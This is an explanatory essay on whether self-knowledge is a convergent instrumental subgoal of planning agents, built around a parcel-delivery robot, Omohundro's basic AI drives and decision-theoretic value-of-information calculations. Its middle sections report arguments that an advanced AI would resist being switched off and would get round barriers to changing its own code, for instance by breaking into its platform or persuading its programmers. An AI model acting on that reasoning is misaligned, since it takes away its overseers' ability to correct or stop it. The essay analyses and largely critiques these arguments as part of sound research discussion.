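# Self-understanding as an instrumental subgoal of planning agents

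## What self-understanding means for a planner

A planning agent chooses what to do by working out where its possible actions lead, several steps ahead, and comparing the results. Chess programs do this, as do some robots and people organising a holiday. To plan for next Thursday, an agent has to assume something about what it will do that day, what it will have to work with and what it will manage to finish. For this reason, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed in 2007 and 2008, as part of a wider argument about the drives of advanced AI, that agents with very different goals will all gain from a good model of themselves. The claim sounds nearly trivial in this general form, but its scope is much less clear, because "a model of itself" could mean a forecast of tomorrow's battery level or the knowledge that the agent runs on a computer that a flood would wreck.

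An imaginary robot helps to distinguish these. It delivers parcels between buildings on a university campus. On Monday morning it receives sixty jobs for the week, some urgent and some far away, and it has one battery and one charging dock.

### The parts of a planner

The robot is a **planner**, meaning it chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences over several steps. Its **horizon** is how far ahead it counts those consequences. With a horizon of one job, it would always take the nearest parcel and would probably run out of battery by Wednesday. With a horizon of a week, it may spend Tuesday night charging at the dock, even though it delivers no parcels during that time. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes the aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards over T steps, where T is the horizon and each step's reward is a number that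 measures progress on the task.

That "way of acting" is the **policy**, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. In Zhu's version, the rule takes in the task and the whole history of observations and actions, and gives a probability for each possible action. For example, if it is raining and the robot has 30% charge and two parcels left, its policy might give a probability of 0.9 to going to the dock. A policy need not involve any planning, since a long enough lookup table could also be one.

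The **world model** is the part of the agent that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions, for instance that the library lift takes four minutes at noon. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) strictly separates it from the planner, which chooses actions according to an objective. One practical reason to separate them is to make faults easier to trace. If the robot arrives late, its engineers need to know whether it mispredicted how long the lift would take or predicted correctly but searched badly for a route.

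A **self-model** is whatever in the agent predicts facts about the agent itself. *Matter, Mind and Models*, a 1965 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, defines one thing as a model of another, for some user, to the extent that the user can answer questions about the second by consulting the first. By that definition, a single number, such as the charge the robot uses per kilometre, is a small self-model if the planner consults it. A full wiring diagram is a larger one. Neither has to be a separate component, and Minsky expected the boundaries of such models to be hard to find. The robot knows something about itself, in the sense used here, if its models hold the information and its planner can use it.

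An old worry is that a self-model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an essay on how artificial reasoners could treat their own computations as events in the world, gives this regress as a reason why no agent can represent itself in full. Minsky saw no paradox, because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, can print its own complete description and still run other computations. He did rule out a machine that analyses every step of its working as the step happens. This matters little for the robot, which only needs to answer a handful of questions and can do so with a rough model.

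### Subgoals that serve many goals

Philosophers separate final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Delivering parcels is the robot's final goal, and charging is an **instrumental subgoal**. Charging would still be useful if the university reassigned the robot to mop floors or patrol car parks, so it is also a **convergent instrumental subgoal**, an intermediate aim that serves very many different final goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the term in nearly the same words.

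Tarsney (2025) gives a sharper version in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Suppose an observer knows nothing about an agent's final goals and represents that ignorance by drawing the goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or excluding any set of goals. On the informal idea that Tarsney sets out to formalise, a subgoal is convergent if a rational agent with goals drawn this way is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney lists information among the subgoals that earlier writers proposed. Self-knowledge is information about the agent itself, so it is at least a natural candidate for a convergent subgoal.

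How useful self-understanding is to a planner depends a good deal on how far ahead it plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Stuart Russell's remark that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and adds that survival is then useful only until the coffee is fetched. Goals of wider scope lead to subgoals on longer time scales. A robot that plans a single trip has almost no use for a forecast of its own condition days later.

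### Four things the robot might know about itself

| Question | What the robot might know |
|---|---|
| What will it do later? | After 5 p.m. it returns to the dock, whatever parcels are left |
| What resources will it have? | At noon on Wednesday its charge will read about 35% |
| Which tasks will it fail? | Three in ten deliveries through the glass-walled lobby go wrong |
| What could damage or stop it? | The loading bay floods, and water would destroy the computer that selects its actions |

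Suppose the robot keeps a log in which each line records the time, the place, the charge reading, the action and whether the job succeeded. Anyone with basic statistics could extract the first three kinds of knowledge from a few months of these records. They might find that the robot usually returns to the dock after five o'clock, that the charge reading drops by a certain amount per kilometre and faster uphill, and that many failures happen in the lobby. These forecasts rely on regularities in behaviour and don't require any information about the robot's cameras, motors or battery cells, which the log doesn't describe. The robot could store these regularities in the same form as the campus bus timetable.

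Roboticists have built planners of this sort. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier systems that judge where a robot is competent purely from counts of past failures at each location. Its own method learns to predict failures caused by errors in the robot's perception. The method did better in simulation than a baseline built on failure frequencies, and the team also tried it on real robots. So knowledge of causes can improve a forecast of failure. But these causes are misreadings of the scene, and a robot could know all about them without any information that its own computer can break. Useful self-knowledge can also be about software alone. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) wished for a theorem-proving program that could notice it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas.

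The fourth kind is different because the robot's log cannot contain the event, as the log ends with the flood. By contrast, a bent wheel shows up in the log as slower trips and a nightly shutdown as a gap in the timestamps, so the robot can learn to expect both. It could even learn from the logs of other robots that machines which enter the loading bay in heavy rain stop reporting. To apply this to itself, it must also believe that it is a machine of the same kind and that its choosing is something such a machine does. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls these connecting beliefs bridge hypotheses. They are revisable, and they tie what an agent registers from the inside, such as a colour or the amount of memory in use, to a physical state.

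The first three kinds make up **behavioural self-prediction**, which is predicting one's own future actions, resource use and failures without an account of what physically produces them. The fourth, **knowledge of physical vulnerability**, is knowing that one's choices come from a physical system that events can damage, alter or stop. That system, the agent's hardware and running software, is its **substrate**.

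The location of the substrate is not always obvious. McCarthy pointed out that the skin gives humans a fairly clear boundary, but the line between self and non-self may be somewhat arbitrary for computer systems. Suppose the delivery robot's planning software runs on a server in the basement of the administration building. If a lorry crushes the robot, the deliveries end but the planner keeps running, whereas a burst pipe in the basement would stop the planner without damaging the robot. The log could look much the same until either accident.

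A self-model can also be designed to exclude the hardware that the system runs on. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained language models on several definitions of what they are. One defined the model as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together with its tools, access and memory, and excluded the hardware and host process as peripheral. Models trained on this definition recognised an identical deployment as themselves in 85 to 100% of cases. They approved of being replaced by an identical deployment in 75 to 100% of cases and by an unrelated one in 0 to 9%, except that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, approved of the unrelated one half the time. The researchers supplied the definition, so the experiment doesn't show what planning alone would produce, but it does show that a model can answer questions about its own replacement fairly coherently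 while treating its hardware as incidental.

### The battery as a borderline case

Charge looks like a resource, and it is also what keeps the computer running. McCarthy's slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (2004) put battery level among the "easy aspects of state", next to available memory. In his notes of the same year McCarthy wrote two formulas about it. In the first, the machine knows that whenever its battery is low it will be aware of the fact:

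∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′)))

In the second formula, the machine knows that this implication does not always hold, perhaps because a sensor has failed. It is the more interesting formula because a failed sensor is a physical fault in the machine. Still, both formulas are about whether the machine learns that its battery is low, and neither describes what an empty battery does to the machine.

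Suppose two delivery robots have the same charge forecast. The first has learned that its charge reading falls by two points per hundred metres and that every job fails at zero. Failed jobs earn nothing, so it plans its visits to the dock and never runs flat. The second also knows that the battery powers the computer that does its planning, so at zero it can make no more choices unless somebody recharges it. The two robots behave identically over an ordinary week, but they differ when a danger doesn't show in the charge reading. If a power connector works loose while the charge is at 90%, the first robot's model predicts no problem, while the second robot has a reason to stop and call for a technician.

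For this reason, careful charging is weak evidence that a robot knows it is physically vulnerable. The cognitive psychologist Stanislas Dehaene, interviewed by the podcast Science Update, imagined a car that could store information for general use and monitor its own knowledge. He said such a car would "care" when its fuel light came on, lowering its consumption and perhaps stopping at the next station. The first robot could do all of this too.

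### Three readings of "convergent"

The sentence "self-knowledge is a convergent instrumental subgoal" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

- The **value claim**: self-knowledge would help the agent, for a wide range of final goals.
- The **motivation claim**: the agent will seek self-knowledge.
- The **selection claim**: training will produce agents that have it.

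*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the gap between value and motivation. In the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things raise the chance of reaching many different goals. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once and do not sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would serve many of his own aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. His objection concerns the pursuit of power, but it also applies to self-understanding. The delivery robot could measure its charge use exactly by driving test laps on an empty car park, but the laps take time, and with sixty parcels waiting it may reasonably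 skip them. It may also have no representation of the fact that it could learn anything from test laps.

Selection can produce self-understanding without the system planning for it or seeking it. Suppose engineers run ten thousand versions of the robot's software through simulated weeks and keep those that deliver the most. The survivors may well forecast their own charge accurately, though none of them set out to learn it. Conversely, a planner that training left ignorant of its own speed might notice the gap and drive the test laps.

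Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. A theoretical calculation can be enough for the value claim. The **value of information** is the expected difference between how well an agent does when it learns some fact about itself before choosing and how well it does when it doesn't.

Supporting the motivation claim requires evidence that agents spend time or battery charge learning about themselves when nobody rewards them for it, and preferably that they stop once the knowledge would not change their plans. An agent's fluent talk about such aims is not enough. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a second model to score a language model's answers for signs of instrumental reasoning, but states that a high score does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts.

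The relevant evidence for the selection claim is either a comparison of systems before, during and after training or a **selection theorem**, which is a proof that any agent performing well enough on given tasks must have a certain internal structure. Such proofs usually define "well enough" in terms of **regret**, the gap between the agent's performance and the best achievable performance.

### Agents outside and inside their world

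The fourth kind of self-knowledge cannot be stated in much of the theory of planning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, watching the screen and looking for the button presses that score best. He is a **dualistic agent**, one that stands outside its environment, so that nothing there can change how it chooses. He therefore never has to think about himself. The standard formal case is AIXI, an idealised agent whose trouble with falling anvils is discussed in a later section. Emmy is an **embedded agent**, one that lives inside the world it acts on. She has no clean channels for input and output, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Every real robot is in Emmy's position, but its planning mathematics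 may still treat it as if it were in Alexei's. Zhu, for example, assumes for simplicity that the agent's body stays fixed, along with what it can observe and do, and says how one could relax this for agents that operate in different bodies. A delivery robot with a fixed-body model can represent a flooded loading bay, but it cannot represent the flood as something that would end its ability to choose.

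An agent that plans far ahead is under pressure to predict its own behaviour, but it is less clear whether that pressure also leads it to learn that it is a physical thing that floods and loose connectors can disable. Two of the works above suggest different answers. Minsky thought that advanced problem-solving depends on planning, and that planning requires a machine to represent its own goals and resources. But he expected no useful way to merge this model of itself with its model of simple objects in the outer world. On this view, a planner could understand itself rather well as a problem-solver and have little idea of itself as an object. According to *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an agent that wants reliable predictions of its own behaviour will eventually have to connect its experience to the hardware it runs on. If that is right, predicting its own behaviour will eventually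 lead a planner to learn about its hardware, though how much planning this takes remains an open question.

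## The argument from basic AI drives

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on programs that change themselves, argued in 2007 that such programs would share certain "drives" whatever their goals were. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro made self-knowledge part of the definition of a self-improving system rather than one of these drives. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes such a system as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better.

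In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that an AI system of any design, whether a neural network, a theorem prover or something else, will have drives to model and improve itself if it is powerful enough and chooses actions that it expects to serve its goals. He listed these two drives before all the others. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

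### The route through self-modification

Omohundro did not number his premises. He ordered them most clearly in a ten-minute talk in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The following argument draws on both the talk and the paper.

1. The system has goals, and it chooses the actions that it predicts will best serve them.
2. Some of the actions open to it are changes to its own software or hardware.
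3. A good change, such as a faster algorithm or a better way of learning, improves everything the system does afterwards.
4. A bad change lasts too. It may stop the system from working, or alter its goals so that it works against the ones it has now.
5. To tell good changes from bad ones in advance, the system needs an accurate model of itself.
6. A system without such a model can build one by studying itself, and the stakes make the study worthwhile.

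So nearly every advanced system with goals will try to understand itself.

The argument depends mostly on the agent having a long horizon. Suppose the delivery robot could change its route planner and deliver one more parcel a week. If the robot plans only one week ahead, the change is worth a single parcel, which hardly justifies an afternoon of testing. If it plans ten years ahead, the change is worth about 520. Mistakes also do more damage over a long horizon. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion or a random mutation gives it the goal of burning them. From then on, it would spend its time destroying the books it had wanted to collect.

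The self-model has to cover goals as well as code. Designers may leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro reasoned that a system with some ability to predict the effects of its actions will realise that its later versions will also want to change themselves. For those changes to serve its present goals, the system should work out what they are and write them down clearly.

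A system's self-understanding also has to cover its weaknesses. At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro told the story of a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a rival. The bird flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution had never removed this mistake because the bird's ancestors didn't live among shiny bumpers. A system that examines its own structure could look for such mistakes before anything in its surroundings triggers them. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro added the condition that the system has this incentive if removing the weaknesses doesn't take too many resources, but he didn't estimate how many it would take.

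### How the hardware gets into the model

At the Foresight Vision Weekend in November 2007, Omohundro said that a self-improving system has a model of its programming language, its program, the logic it reasons with and "the hardware that it is sitting on". It also learns by watching its own code run. He then argued that any sufficiently advanced goal-driven AI will want to take this form.

Omohundro included hardware in his description of a self-improving system before he argued that other systems would want to become one, so his argument doesn't directly answer whether planning agents learn that they are physical things. It gives a system a reason to improve itself, but how much the system then needs to know about its hardware depends on which improvements are available. In one of his examples from the Singularity Summit, a computer has a small, fast cache and a larger main memory, with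 limited bandwidth between them. Keeping data compressed in main memory and uncompressing it in the cache might make the system faster overall. To discover this trick, the system has to know the sizes and speeds of its memories, but it doesn't have to know that water would ruin them.

Omohundro came closer to discussing physical vulnerability when he wrote about how systems would protect their goals. He expected a system to store its goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible future a number for how desirable it is. In the 2008 paper, he predicted that systems would harden their hardware against unwanted changes, keep copies of the utility function in several places and use error-correcting techniques against accidental damage. A system would have reason to take these precautions only if it knew that its goals were stored in physical memory that could be corrupted. Omohundro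 assumed that an advanced system would know this and didn't describe how it would find out.

### The chess robot and the off switch

The best-known part of the argument is about self-protection, and it does not depend on self-modification. In the Foresight talk, Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it wins in the future. It can't win any more games if somebody turns it off, so it will do everything in its power to stop them, although nobody gave it a desire to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this reasoning and could explain it to his friends. He also reported that some adults in his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

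The nephew was right that the inference is easy. Most of the difficulty is in a premise the story leaves unstated, that the robot can predict which events would turn it off and what would follow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state this premise for a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Such a system has a strong incentive to preserve itself, they write, assuming it predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. The argument derives self-protection from knowledge of physical vulnerability, but gives no reason to expect the system to have that knowledge.

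An ordinary chess program doesn't know that it can be unplugged, because it searches only through board positions, and none of them represents a pulled plug. Searching forty moves ahead instead of twenty wouldn't help, because it would only add more board positions. Omohundro could fairly reply that he meant a far more powerful system that acts in a world with people and power cables. But such a system would discover its off switch because its world model is broad, and a longer planning horizon would only make that discovery more important to its plans.

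Whether an agent protects itself also depends on its exact goal. If a robot's goal is to win as large a share of its games as possible, however many it plays, turning it off after a win doesn't lower that share. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, the weaker of which decides to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control. The weaker AI acts on its knowledge that it can cease to exist, so an agent that doesn't protect itself may still understand that it is vulnerable.

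The two arguments can be combined. A robot that studies its hardware to improve it will probably come across its power supply, and the chess argument then gives it a reason to guard that supply. Omohundro presented self-protection as a parallel to the protection of goals and did not make this connection. The combined argument is still the most direct route from his premises to knowledge of physical vulnerability, though it applies only to a system that has some prospect of changing itself.

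### The route through planning

Many planners have no way to rewrite their own code. A simpler argument applies to them.

1. A long plan includes steps that the planner will carry out later.
2. The result depends on what the planner actually does at that point, what resources it has left and which steps it gets wrong.
3. A planner that predicts these things more accurately will usually choose better plans.

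So an accurate self-model helps any planner whose plans extend far enough for its actions, resources and failures to make a difference.

Minsky made most of this argument in 1965, when he remarked that planning requires a machine to represent its own goals and resources. Omohundro used the idea in passing in his 2008 paper, but not as a premise in his argument for self-knowledge. He described a chess machine that keeps count of its wins in its memory and could increase the number directly. To evaluate this option, the machine uses a model of the world and of itself acting in it. It predicts that a version of itself that spent its time increasing the counter would win no additional games, so it goes back to playing chess. The machine could use the same model to decide which opening to study next, without any change to its code.

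The most influential list of convergent subgoals also omits self-understanding. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which refined Omohundro's drives into the thesis of instrumental convergence, lists five: self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. This list supports self-understanding only indirectly, through cognitive enhancement. An agent that knows its weaknesses can reason better, but an agent can also improve its reasoning in general, by learning statistics for example, while learning little about itself.

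The weak point in the argument from planning is that a planner may be able to predict its own behaviour without a separate self-model. A textbook planner works out its later steps by assuming that it will make the best available choice at each one, so its plan already predicts its behaviour. The prediction is wrong when the agent doesn't behave as planned. Suppose the delivery robot spends Sunday night calculating an excellent route for Thursday, but on Thursday a corridor is closed and it has to recalculate in two seconds. Routes calculated that quickly are usually poor. A robot whose self-model includes this limitation will leave some slack in Thursday's schedule.

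Even then, the robot can often do without the knowledge by replanning. If it can rearrange Thursday's deliveries on Thursday without any loss, a bad forecast on Monday does little harm. Self-prediction matters most when the robot must commit early, such as by promising on Monday to deliver an urgent package at noon on Thursday. A planner with a long horizon tends to face more such commitments, but the number also depends on the task.

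The argument from planning applies to far more agents than the argument from self-modification, but as it stands it supports a weaker conclusion. It supports only the claim that the robot has reason to predict its own behaviour, because none of the three premises requires it to know what kind of object produces its actions and failures.

### Knowing that there is code to change

Omohundro's premise about self-modification can affect a system's choices only if the system sees self-modification as an option. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an article in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, says that an agent that chooses actions for their consequences will by default acquire subgoals about its code, provided it understands enough to know that it has code and that the code matters to its goals.

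The condition makes Omohundro's argument partly circular. A system must already know roughly what it is before it can want detailed self-knowledge as a means of improving itself. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a little self-knowledge can lead to more. A robot that learns from a maintenance manual that it runs on software has a reason to read further. However, the argument doesn't explain how a system gets its first piece of self-knowledge. A robot whose world model contains corridors, lifts and parcels but no computers could plan years ahead without ever considering a change to its program.

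Arbital also has a reply for defenders of the argument. An agent that optimises for some result may also optimise an internal property that affects the result, even if it has no explicit model of the connection. For example, the delivery robot might try out different driving styles and keep the ones that deliver the most parcels. Suppose gentle driving delivers the most because it shakes the circuit boards less, so the software crashes less often. The robot now takes better care of its hardware, but it still doesn't know that it has circuit boards. This reply preserves the claim that agents will be under pressure to modify themselves but gives up the claim about self-knowledge, because the robot benefits without understanding itself.

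A more practical objection is that engineers could deny a system access to its code. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro answered that an intelligent system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. Even a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own source code might build other agents to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make changes there. Arbital adds that a system without direct access might break into the platform it runs on, use a robot to operate an outside console or persuade its programmers to make the change. These replies concern ability and are plausible for a very capable system, but they all assume that the system already understands its situation well. They show that barriers won't necessarily stop such a system from modifying itself, but they give no further reason to expect that a system without that understanding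 will acquire it.

### A good change may look bad from the inside

A change can make a system more capable and still be bad for its current goals, which casts doubt on the premise that good changes pay off. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor threatens the original in the same way that a very capable AI threatens humans.

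Salib argues that giving a successor the same training objective would not ensure that it shares the AI's goals, because training can instil goals that differ from the objective. He cites an AI that received rewards for opening chests and needed one key for each. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

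Suppose an AI receives rewards for making paperclips and comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor on the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is better at making paperclips, but it is a disaster for the original AI because it will divert metal to a process that the original doesn't care about, and may destroy the original if the original gets in the way.

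Whether an AI would hold back depends on when it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise this danger, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and alignment hardest. If he is right, an AI will usually understand the risk before it can improve itself and will wait until it has solved alignment.

Omohundro called self-modification a very sensitive action that a system would think about carefully, and Salib treats that caution as a reason for the system to hold off, perhaps for a long time. This weakens the case for self-improvement, but it may strengthen the case for self-knowledge, because an AI that doesn't understand its own goals cannot recognise that a successor might have different ones. It also cannot pass its goals on, since according to Salib it would first have to interpret them fully.

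However, self-study may be very hard. Omohundro wrote as though a system that lacks a good self-model can make one. Salib points out that the learned goals of current systems are spread over billions of weights and may be as hard for the systems to read as for their developers. Self-study could therefore take more effort than it is worth for a long time, even for an agent that recognises its benefit. Salib also mentions an easier kind of improvement, in which an AI leaves its program alone and gets faster hardware. He considers this relatively low in risk, though he warns that running much faster could itself give an AI new priorities. An AI that took this path would have to learn a lot about chips but might learn little about its goals.

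### Drives, actions and things worth having

Omohundro's conclusion is about what systems will do, but several of his premises are about what would be good for them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objects to the word "drive" and regards the behaviours as actions that an agent takes because they serve its goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the value claim from the motivation claim, a distinction that Thorstad's bank robbery example illustrated.

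Omohundro has a fairly good answer to Hibbard, because he never used "drive" to mean an urge that operates regardless of circumstances. At the Singularity Summit, he said that an agent doesn't have to follow a drive that contradicts its explicit goals, but that ignoring the drive has an economic cost. Agents follow the drives "unless there is an explicit payoff for them not to." Under this definition, much of the disagreement is about words.

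The words "drive" and "action" lead to different predictions. If self-study is a drive, we would expect an advanced agent to study every part of itself more or less continually. If it is an action like any other, the agent will study whatever affects its next decisions and stop when further study isn't worth the time. The delivery robot might measure how much charge it uses on hills, because its route includes one, and never investigate its motors. Hibbard's word, "action", fits Omohundro's reasoning better, since on Omohundro's account an agent compares the consequences of its options and picks the best, which doesn't favour self-knowledge for its own sake.

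Gallow's distinction is harder to answer. A defender can say that self-knowledge is unlike robbing a bank, as it usually harms nobody and conflicts with few other goals. The agent also needs to acquire it only once and can use it for as long as it plans ahead, so a long enough horizon should make it worthwhile. This argument is reasonable for self-knowledge that takes little effort to acquire, such as a charge forecast. It is much weaker for a complete model of the agent's own program, because the agent could use the same time and computing power for other things. An agent that has never noticed that its two-second routes are poor also has no reason to investigate them.

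### What the formal model covers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to give Omohundro's argument a mathematical form. They divide the universe into n regions. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the region's next state depends on that action and its present state. Actions can require resources, use them up or produce more of them. The agent judges the final state s of the universe by adding up its utility for each region:

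U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It then picks whichever sequence of actions leads to the highest total, out of all the sequences that its resources allow.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect powerful agents to seize resources even in regions they don't care about, meaning regions where nothing that happens affects their utility. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that gives back any resources it borrows and produces some new ones. They use solar panels as an example of actions that return the resources they use, since building the panels takes energy that they later give back. Suppose an agent's plan produces no new resources in a region it doesn't care about. If a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the rest of the plan leaves free, the agent can add it without making the outcome any worse. The additional resources may then allow the agent to do better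 elsewhere.

The result supports the general pattern of Omohundro's reasoning, in which something useful for many goals appears in the best plan for each of them, but it doesn't address self-knowledge. The agent in the model isn't located in any of the regions. Running short of resources can limit its possible actions, but no event in any region can damage its decision procedure. It is like Alexei in *Embedded Agency*, who plays a video game from outside the game's world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it would be better to model the agent as continuous with its environment.

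Treating self-knowledge as a resource would not extend the result to cover it. The definition of a resource is broad enough to include technology, and a self-model could count as technology that makes new actions possible. But an agent that can pick the best of all feasible plans already knows how every region will respond to everything it does. It has nothing left to learn about itself or anything else, so information has no value to it. Self-knowledge can only be valued for an agent that must choose while uncertain about itself.

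## What self-knowledge is worth: calculations from decision theory

Decision theory can quantify how much self-knowledge would help an agent. This quantity, the value of information, is often zero, even for an agent that knows very little about itself, and for some agents it is negative.

### A robot that doesn't know its own strength

Suppose the delivery robot's motor is either strong or weak, and the robot assigns each a probability of 0.5. It can take a long route over a hill, which gives a reward of 10 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. On this route, it arrives with probability 0.9 if the motor is strong and 0.3 if the motor is weak. It can also take a short route, which gives a certain reward of 5.

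The long route is worth 9 on average to a strong robot and 3 to a weak one. A robot that doesn't know its strength averages these and gets 6, which is more than the 5 it would get from the short route, so it takes the long route. If it can learn its strength before choosing, it will take the long route if it is strong, for an average of 9, and the short route if it is weak, for 5. It can then expect (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, so the knowledge is worth 7 − 6 = 1.

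If the short route yields only 2, the knowledge is worth nothing. A robot that discovers it is weak still takes the long route, because 3 is more than 2. A robot that learns its strength therefore gets 6 on average, the same as one that doesn't find out. The knowledge would help it predict its own failures much better but wouldn't change what it does. Knowledge is also worthless if the short route yields more than 9, because then even a strong robot should take it. The value is highest, at 1.5, when the short route yields exactly 6 and the uninformed robot has no reason to prefer either route.

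Rough self-knowledge can also be worthless. Suppose the robot has a self-test that is right 80% of the time. If the result is "weak", the long route is worth only 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, so the robot takes the short one. The test raises the robot's expected value by 0.4, to 6.4. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the long route is still worth 5.4 after a "weak" result, so the robot ignores the test. In this example, a test must be right more than two-thirds of the time to be useful.

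### Good's theorem

The same calculation works for any set of acts a, hypotheses h about the agent and test results e. If U(a, h) is the utility of doing a when h is true, the value of the information is

V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) U(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ P(h) U(a, h)

The term before the minus sign is what the agent can expect, averaged over the possible results, if it waits for the result and then picks the best act. The term after it is the most the agent can expect if it chooses now. For the robot with a perfect test, these terms are 7 and 6.

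In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that V is never negative if the information is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces a closely related argument to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published it in 1931. Given any possible result, the best act is at least as good as the act the agent would have chosen without knowing it. Since this holds for every result, it also holds on average. The gain is zero only when a single act is best whatever the result.

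Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that a "free" test must take no time and forgo no opportunities, as well as cost no money. They also stress that the theorem is about expectations. If a strong robot's 80% accurate test wrongly reports "weak", the robot will take 5 when it could have expected 9, but it was still right to run the test.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's proof has other conditions, several of which Skyrms lists in *The Value of Knowledge*, and self-study can easily violate some of them. One is that making the observation doesn't change anything that the success of the acts depends on. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and lights it to make sure it is dry. An agent that tests itself can violate this condition because it will later need the thing it tests. For example, a robot that measures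 its strength by hauling heavy loads uphill wears out its motor.

The agent must also be certain that it will draw the right conclusion from the result and then choose the best act. Ahmed and Salow call this condition essential to the proof. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from every experiment but then picks the worst option available, and so is better off learning nothing. Oddly, the condition means that an agent needs some self-knowledge before it can use the theorem to justify acquiring more. A robot that doesn't know how it will react to test results cannot conclude from Good's argument that it should test itself.

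Ahmed and Salow go further and argue that free information can harm an agent that doesn't know exactly what it has learned. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to three adjacent numbers, so if the hand is at 52, the agent learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. The agent is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, which each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. Before looking, the agent should decline both. After looking, it sees that two of the three remaining numbers are odd, buys the bet on odd and loses. The true number is always the middle one, and both its neighbours have the opposite parity, so the agent loses wherever the hand points.

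An agent that knew exactly what its evidence was would avoid this trap, because only one position of the hand produces that evidence. So the harm comes from a gap in the agent's self-knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can have evidence without knowing that it does, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obvious.

The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. A robot might be able to say only that the chance its motor is weak is between 30% and 70%. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's result does not hold for agents with such imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how these agents should make decisions.

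Skyrms shows that Good's result also holds when an agent thinks something over instead of making an observation. The agent can expect to do at least as well after thinking as before, provided it trusts the process. Roughly, this means its current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might have afterwards. This matters for self-knowledge because a robot could learn a good deal about itself without moving, for instance by running its route planner on old problems and checking how often the planner makes mistakes.

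### The cost of a self-model

However, thinking and test laps take time. Suppose a lap that reveals the robot's strength lowers its total utility by 3. The knowledge adds only 1 per trip, so the lap isn't worthwhile for a single trip. If the robot faces the same choice every day and has no other way to learn its strength, it breaks even on the third day and is 17 ahead after twenty. A longer horizon can therefore make self-knowledge worth acquiring, as long as the knowledge stays true. If the engineers replace the motor every two days, the robot never recovers the 3 it lost on the lap.

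The robot usually has another way to learn, because its ordinary work also tests its motor. If it takes the long route and fails, it should raise its probability of having a weak motor from 50% to 87.5%, since weak robots fail seven times as often as strong ones. The long route is then worth only 3.75, and the robot should switch. It has learned nearly everything it needed from one failed trip, so the real benefit of the lap is less than 17.

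Calculating V also takes time. The planner has to find the best plan without the test and then the best plan for each possible result, so a test with ten possible results requires eleven rounds of planning. A robot with two seconds to pick a route should probably pick one without calculating V. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worth doing, but that estimate takes time too, so at some point the robot has to rely on a rule of thumb. A robot that never calculates V may still get most of the benefit of self-knowledge from a rule such as "check the charge before every hill."

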